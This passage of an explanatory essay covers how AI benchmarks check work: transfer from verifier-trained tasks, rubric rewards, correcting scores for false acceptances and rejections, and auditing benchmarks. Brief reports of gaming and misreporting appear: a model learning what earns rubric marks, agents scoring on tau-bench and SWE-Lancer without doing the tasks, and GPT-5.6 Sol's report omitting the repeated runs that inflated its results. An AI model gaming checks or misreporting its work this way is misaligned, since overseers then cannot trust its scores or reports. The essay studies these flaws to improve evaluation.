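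These differences are evidence against complete transfer, but they don't test the verifier's law, because work in both fields is easy to check. The separate indexes also can't show whether models are improving faster in checkable fields than in others, because, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, the method scales each index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. The mathematics index can show that a model stands out from other models, but not that all models are progressing faster in mathematics than in other fields.

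### What training experiments show

An experiment can separate the effects of training from other differences between models. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same learning method and number of prompts. They changed only the prompts and the source of the reward.

For some runs the reward came from a verifier. For others it came from a reward model, an AI model that has learned from people's preferences to score a whole response. The reward model never saw a reference answer. These are some of the results, in per cent:

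| Training prompts | Source of reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) | Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 49.0 | 34.3 |
| Questions from many fields | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 38.9 | 35.1 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 |

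The strongest evidence for transfer is in coding. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised the coding score by 24.4 points, although the mathematics prompts contained almost no programming. But training on chat raised it by 23.8 points, which suggests that much of the gain came from bringing out coding ability the model already had, rather than from anything specific to mathematics.

Science scores did not improve in the same way. Training on mathematics with a verifier left the GPQA score unchanged, and training on questions from many fields lowered it by 4.5 points, or about nine of the 198 questions in this version. A difference of so few questions may be due to chance.

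In open-ended chat, where a model judge compares responses with those of another model, training with a verifier raised the score considerably, but only to about half of what training on chat with a reward model achieved. More data didn't close the gap, as General-Reasoner-4B, a 2025 model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions, scored 30.3%. Yin and colleagues conclude that a verifier does not reward the qualities that make a good conversation.

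The results also complicate the verifier's law. A reward model without access to the right answers was almost as useful for mathematics as a verifier that had them. The verifier was slightly better only on the hardest problems, with 14.3% against 11.7% on AIME. But training the reward model required a large set of human preferences, so the verifier is still much cheaper.

The effects could differ in much larger models, and chat is only a rough substitute for research because a friendly, well-organised response may please a judge without containing any original thought. But this is experimental evidence, and it shows that gains from checkable tasks can spread widely and still leave a large gap on work that has no answer key.

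#### Learning the answer format

Some apparent transfer comes from learning how to present an answer. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), researchers trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. Its score on MATH-500, a set of ordinary mathematics problems, rose from 13% to 65%.

The original model had scored so low largely because it didn't put its answers where the grading program looked for them. Training it to imitate examples fixed this and raised the score to 55%. Training with a verifier then added 10 points, which are better evidence of transfer than the full 52-point rise.

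Yin and colleagues checked for the same effect and found little of it on MATH500. Only 1.8% of the original model's answers had correct reasoning in the wrong format. Training on mathematics with a verifier cut reasoning errors from 26.6% to 19.6%, so most of the gain came from better reasoning. They did not report this breakdown for the much larger rise in coding scores.

### Rewards without an answer key

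If skill doesn't carry over far enough, developers can try to train directly on work that is hard to check. One way is to have a model grade each response against a rubric of weighted criteria, much as in PaperBench, and use the total score as the reward.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) shows that an answer key is a rubric with a single criterion, "the answer is correct". With several criteria, a report that meets three gets a higher reward than one that meets two, so the model can learn during training even when every attempt falls short. In Wei's terms, the rubric makes solutions easier to rank but makes the verdicts noisier.

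Rubrics can also help where an answer key exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that deduct marks for faulty steps in mathematical reasoning, which grading only the final answer would miss. It also cites a study in which combining verifiable rewards for closed questions with rubric rewards for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone.

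Yin and colleagues tried a similar mixture, half mathematics prompts and half chat prompts, with their reward model in place of rubrics. When the reward model scored both halves, the trained model got 78.6% on MATH500 and 54.0% on AlpacaEval. When a verifier scored the mathematics half instead, the mathematics score rose to 81.0%, the best in the comparison, but the chat score fell to 46.5%. Training on chat alone gave the best chat score, 61.2%, though it used twice as many chat prompts.

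A rubric's flaws also matter more in training than in grading. A human analyst may never notice that a rubric gives no credit for questioning the ticket data, but a model that makes thousands of attempts will learn what earns marks. If the benchmark uses the same rubric and judge, scores can rise without the reports getting any better. Yin and colleagues reduced this risk by using one AI model to reward the responses and a different one to judge them, but both models may still favour qualities that human readers don't.

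## How should a benchmark be built when checking is imperfect?

A benchmark score is the share of a model's work that the verifier accepts, which may differ from the share that is correct. The difference depends on how often the verifier accepts wrong work and how often it rejects correct work. Benchmark makers who can estimate these error rates can correct the score and see which design would need less correction.

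### The score and the true success rate

Let p be the true success rate, the share of tasks that the model really solves. Let a be the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong work that the verifier accepts, and let b be the false rejection rate, the share of right work that it rejects. Then:

score = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and solves 60 of them, so p = 0.60. If b = 0.05, the verifier accepts 57 of the 60 right solutions. If a = 0.30, it also accepts 12 of the 40 wrong ones. The score is 0.69, nine percentage points too high.

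The same verifier would give a perfect model a score of only 95%. The two kinds of mistake cancel out when p = a/(a + b), or about 86% here, so models weaker than that score too high and stronger ones score too low.

Rearranging the formula gives the true success rate:

p = (score − a) / (1 − a − b)

In the example, the corrected score is 0.39/0.65, or 0.60. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. The verifier also shrinks the gap between two models in proportion to the denominator. With a denominator of 0.65, a true lead of ten points looks like 6.5. If the denominator is zero, the verifier accepts right and wrong work equally often, so the score is useless.

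False acceptances inflate scores most on very hard benchmarks, where most submissions are wrong. GPT-6 Astra settled 3% of the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős. A verifier that accepted 3% of wrong proofs would have roughly doubled that score, which is a good reason to require formal proofs there.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar. The model recognised 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so a was 3.2%, and 61 of 70 similar pairs, so b was 12.9%. By the formula, a raw rate of 5% similar pairs would mean a true rate of about 2%. The researchers treated any raw rate below 3.2% as zero, since false acceptances alone could explain it.

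### The ceiling from wrong answer keys

Wrong answer keys limit the score a model can get by answering correctly, as in Humanity's Last Exam. If 10% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90%.

Epoch's audit found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. If the correct answer had been marked wrong on all of them, a model that solved every problem would have scored 58%. When a benchmark accepts almost no wrong answers, a model's true success rate can be estimated by dividing its score by the highest score that correct answers can earn. If that maximum is 90%, a model that scores 45% has an estimated true success rate of 50%. This assumes that the model is equally good at the faulty questions and the sound ones.

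### When the correction makes things worse

Experts are expensive, so benchmark makers may want to estimate a and b once and use them for every model. But a verifier may make more mistakes on one model's work than on another's. Suppose model B writes more convincing wrong answers than model A, and b is 5% for both:

| Model | True success rate | Wrong work accepted | Score | Score after correcting with a = 0.30 |
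|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 69% | 60% |
| B | 55% | 50% | 75% | 69% |

The raw scores put the weaker model six points ahead, and the correction widens its false lead to nine.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a case in which an LLM judge reversed the ranking of two models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind. Both results looked statistically significant. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with 1 − a − b at only 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen.

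Estimating a and b separately for each model removed the false confidence but made the margin of error too wide to be useful. Lee and colleagues point out that the correction still works when models differ in accuracy. This is true as long as the judge's error rates stay the same from model to model, so benchmark makers need at least some expert grades for each model to check those rates.

### Estimating the two error rates

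To estimate a and b, experts can regrade a random sample that includes both accepted and rejected work. The rejected work is needed because a is the share of all wrong work that the verifier accepts, so calculating it requires an estimate of how much wrong work the verifier rejects.

The share of accepted answers that are wrong can be very different from *a*, the share of wrong answers that are accepted. When Yu and colleagues added stronger tests to SWE-bench Verified, the leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. If the new tests were right, 21% of the patches that had passed were wrong, and the original tests had accepted 16.6 of every 37.8 wrong patches, so *a* was about 44%.

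Benchmark makers can find the worst faults before hiring experts by submitting work of known quality. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran an agent that returned empty responses on the airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test. The agent scored 38%, compared with 35% for one built on GPT-4o. Some tasks involved impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the scoring program counted doing nothing as success. Submitting a known correct solution similarly tests for false rejections. But neither test shows how the verifier handles plausible mistakes, so experts still need to regrade real attempts.

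### Combining automatic and expert grades

Suppose a verifier accepts 345 of a model's 500 attempts, or 69%. Experts then regrade 50 of the attempts, chosen at random:

| Verifier's verdict | Experts say right | Experts say wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 28 | 6 | 34 |
| Reject | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 50 |

This gives a = 6/20, or 30%, and b = 2/30, or about 7%. With these rates, the correction lowers the score from 69% to about 62%.

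Another method, prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), doesn't need a and b. It measures how much too high or low the automatic score is in the expert sample, then subtracts that error from the automatic score on the other attempts. Here, the verifier accepted 34 attempts in the sample but only 30 were right, so its score was eight points too high. It accepted 311 of the other 450 attempts, or 69.1%, so the estimate is 61.1%.

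The 95% margin of error is:

±1.96 × √(v₁/50 + v₂/450)

To find v₁, score each regraded attempt as 1 for a false acceptance, −1 for a false rejection and 0 for a correct verdict, and take the variance of these numbers. It is 0.154. The variance of the verifier's verdicts on the other 450 attempts, v₂, is 0.213. The margin is then about 12 points:

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
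| Automatic score alone | 69% | ±4 points |
| Expert sample alone | 60% | ±14 points |
| Both combined | 61% | ±12 points |

The automatic score has the smallest margin of error because it uses all 500 attempts, but that margin doesn't account for the verifier's mistakes. All three margins treat the tasks as a random sample from a larger pool of similar tasks, and the uncertainty from sampling would remain even with a perfect verifier. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that one model's average scores on a 198-question test ranged from 74% to 80% across different settings, and the differences were not statistically significant.

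Combining the grades helps only a little in this example, because experts alone could get the same margin by grading 68 attempts instead of 50. A better verifier would save more work. If it had made only two mistakes in the sample, one in each direction, the margin would have been seven points, and experts alone would have needed to grade about 170 attempts to match it.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a model judge no better than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of expert grades needed. The savings in their experiments were even smaller. This is a serious limit for the newest models, because no better model may exist to judge them. Checking programs and proof kernels can avoid this limit, since they don't need to be able to solve the problems they check.

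The correction based on a and b also needs an accurate judge. Lee and colleagues compare it with having experts grade the same number of attempts directly. Their formula implies that, for a judge equally good at recognising right and wrong work, the correction gives less uncertainty only if the judge is correct more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is an easier task for the judge.

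Choosing which attempts to regrade can also help. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) divide the work into groups and sample each separately, which can substantially reduce the margin of error. Experts might regrade more attempts from a group where the verifier often errs, as long as the final estimate weights each group by its true size. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting by using automatic scores to organise a simple sample for human grading. More elaborate corrections should then be used only if their benefits justify their full cost.

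### Choosing a way to check

Each way of checking limits which tasks a benchmark can include:

| Method | What it admits | What it excludes | What an evaluation costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Problems with a known, definite answer | Proofs, and questions nobody has answered | At most 30 seconds of computing per FrontierMath answer |
| Checking program | Unsolved problems whose solution is a concrete object | Most general theorems, and proofs that no such object exists | 222,778 quick comparisons for the Hadamard matrix, but each problem needs its own program |
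| Formal proof | Statements that Lean and Mathlib can express | Fields that Mathlib barely covers, and good arguments with a gap | About 100 seconds to check 2.5 million lines, but up to $300 per conjecture for the model's attempt |
| Tests | Programs whose behaviour examples can check | Readability, design and behaviour on untried inputs | Computing time, plus repairs, which took 404 hours for SWE-bench Pro |
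| Rubric with a model judge | Open-ended work whose merits somebody can list in advance | Merits and faults that the rubric's author didn't foresee | A run of the judge, in place of tens of expert hours per PaperBench submission |
| Expert | Anything an expert can understand | Large numbers of attempts | About a day and a half of work per proof in First Proof |

Expert grading is slow and hard to repeat consistently. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts grade AI answers to executive decision tasks, warns that a new group of experts would give different scores. Adding newer models becomes impractical once the original experts are unavailable.

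A sensible compromise is to grade everything automatically and have experts regrade a sample for each important model. At First Proof's rate, regrading 50 of 500 proofs would take 75 days of expert work, instead of 750 for all of them. Such a sample can reveal a lot. METR's maintainer study found a 24-point gap between how often code passed the tests and how often it was acceptable to maintainers.

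This compromise cannot make up for badly chosen tasks. If a benchmark includes only problems with numerical answers, regrading those answers more carefully won't show whether a model can write a proof.

### Reducing the errors

Repairing a benchmark is more useful than correcting its scores afterward, and AI models can now do much of the searching for faults. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* describes a three-stage audit. Statistics flag questions with unusual patterns of right and wrong answers, such as those that weak models answer correctly more often than strong ones. A model judge then reviews the flagged questions, and experts make the final decision. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions ranked most suspicious were flawed. The audit makes good use of experts' time, but this result doesn't show how many flaws the statistics missed.

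Comparing the answers of several models is an even simpler way to find wrong answer keys. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on a study that gave 12 models 5,406 questions from MMLU. Of the 69 disputed questions, 63 had wrong keys. That is only 1.2% of the questions tested, but it matters when leading models are a point or two apart. This method can't find errors that the models share with the key.

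Repairing a benchmark also changes its scores, and readers can mistake the change for progress. According to backlist's *Agentic benchmarks are riddled with defects*, the makers of Terminal-Bench fixed 31% of its tasks, and every model's score rose by 6 to 12 points. Benchmark makers should therefore number their versions and rerun older models on each new version.

Benchmark builders can also pay outsiders to report errors. Humanity's Last Exam ran a bug bounty after its release, but FutureHouse's later audit still found many faulty answers. A bounty finds the errors that people happen to notice, so it can't replace an audit of a random sample.

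Bounties also work best when anyone can read the questions, but some benchmarks, such as FrontierMath, keep them private to prevent contamination. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) adds that proprietary benchmarks limit access and depend on their owners' continued goodwill. Giving independent auditors confidential access would partly solve this problem.

Publishing transcripts lets outsiders check how a model got its score. Epoch AI provides a log viewer for benchmark runs it carries out itself. Transcripts can show what a model's own report omits. In InnovationEval, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol's final report left out the repeated runs that had inflated its results. However, transcripts can also reveal private questions, so for some benchmarks only auditors should see them.

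Benchmark makers should also state in advance what a score will not show. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published machine-learning methods, identifies the lack of a comparison with human researchers as its main gap. Readers then know that a high score shows an agent beat the published method, but doesn't show that it would beat a researcher with the same time and computing power.

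### Checklists and independent reviews

Several reviews suggest that these practices are far from standard. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson et al., 2025) covers about 100 studies of benchmarks' shortcomings, including poor documentation, contamination and commercial incentives that favour record scores.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) examined 445 benchmarks for construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, whose researchers led the review, roughly half of the benchmarks test abstract qualities such as "reasoning" without a clear, uncontested definition. Only about half justify the claim that they measure what they should, and 38% reuse material from existing benchmarks or exams. The review makes eight recommendations and comes with a checklist. The first recommendation is to define the ability being tested,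 which would be necessary even with a perfect verifier. Several others, such as analysing errors and using statistics to compare models, would also help when verifiers are imperfect.

Zhu and colleagues created the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for tests of AI agents. It has three parts:

- Task validity: an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure.
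- Outcome validity: the verifier accepts the result if and only if the agent has solved the task.
- Reporting: the makers disclose the benchmark's limits and explain how to interpret the scores.

Applying the checklist to ten popular benchmarks revealed flaws in task validity in seven, flaws in outcome validity in seven, and weaknesses in reporting in all ten. On SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without completing any of the tasks. The checklist also helped improve CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reducing the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. These are strong results for a checklist, but benchmark makers who use it to grade their own benchmarks may overlook their mistakes.

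For model judges, Fiedler recommends reporting both error rates with margins of error and stating whether the makers estimated them separately for each model. When the judge is poor, the makers should make a weaker claim rather than look for the correction that gives the best result. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every coding leaderboard have an "audit trail" with audit results, hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked solutions and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. The second score would be especially useful because readers could see whether the flawed tasks affect the ranking.

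In October 2026, Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, which audits benchmarks and is meant to be a consistent source of information on their quality. It labels each benchmark it reviews "Verified", "Flawed" (like SWE-bench Verified) or "Not enough info" (like FrontierCode 1.1).

A public label helps people who choose AI models by their scores but don't have time to read audits. Epoch has relevant experience from auditing FrontierMath, but it also makes benchmarks, so someone else should review the ones it makes. Labels don't show how far off a score is likely to be. A benchmark with a 5% false rejection rate may still be good enough to compare two models that are 20 points apart, while one with a 30% false acceptance rate may not be. Publishing estimates of both rates alongside each label would let readers judge this themselves.
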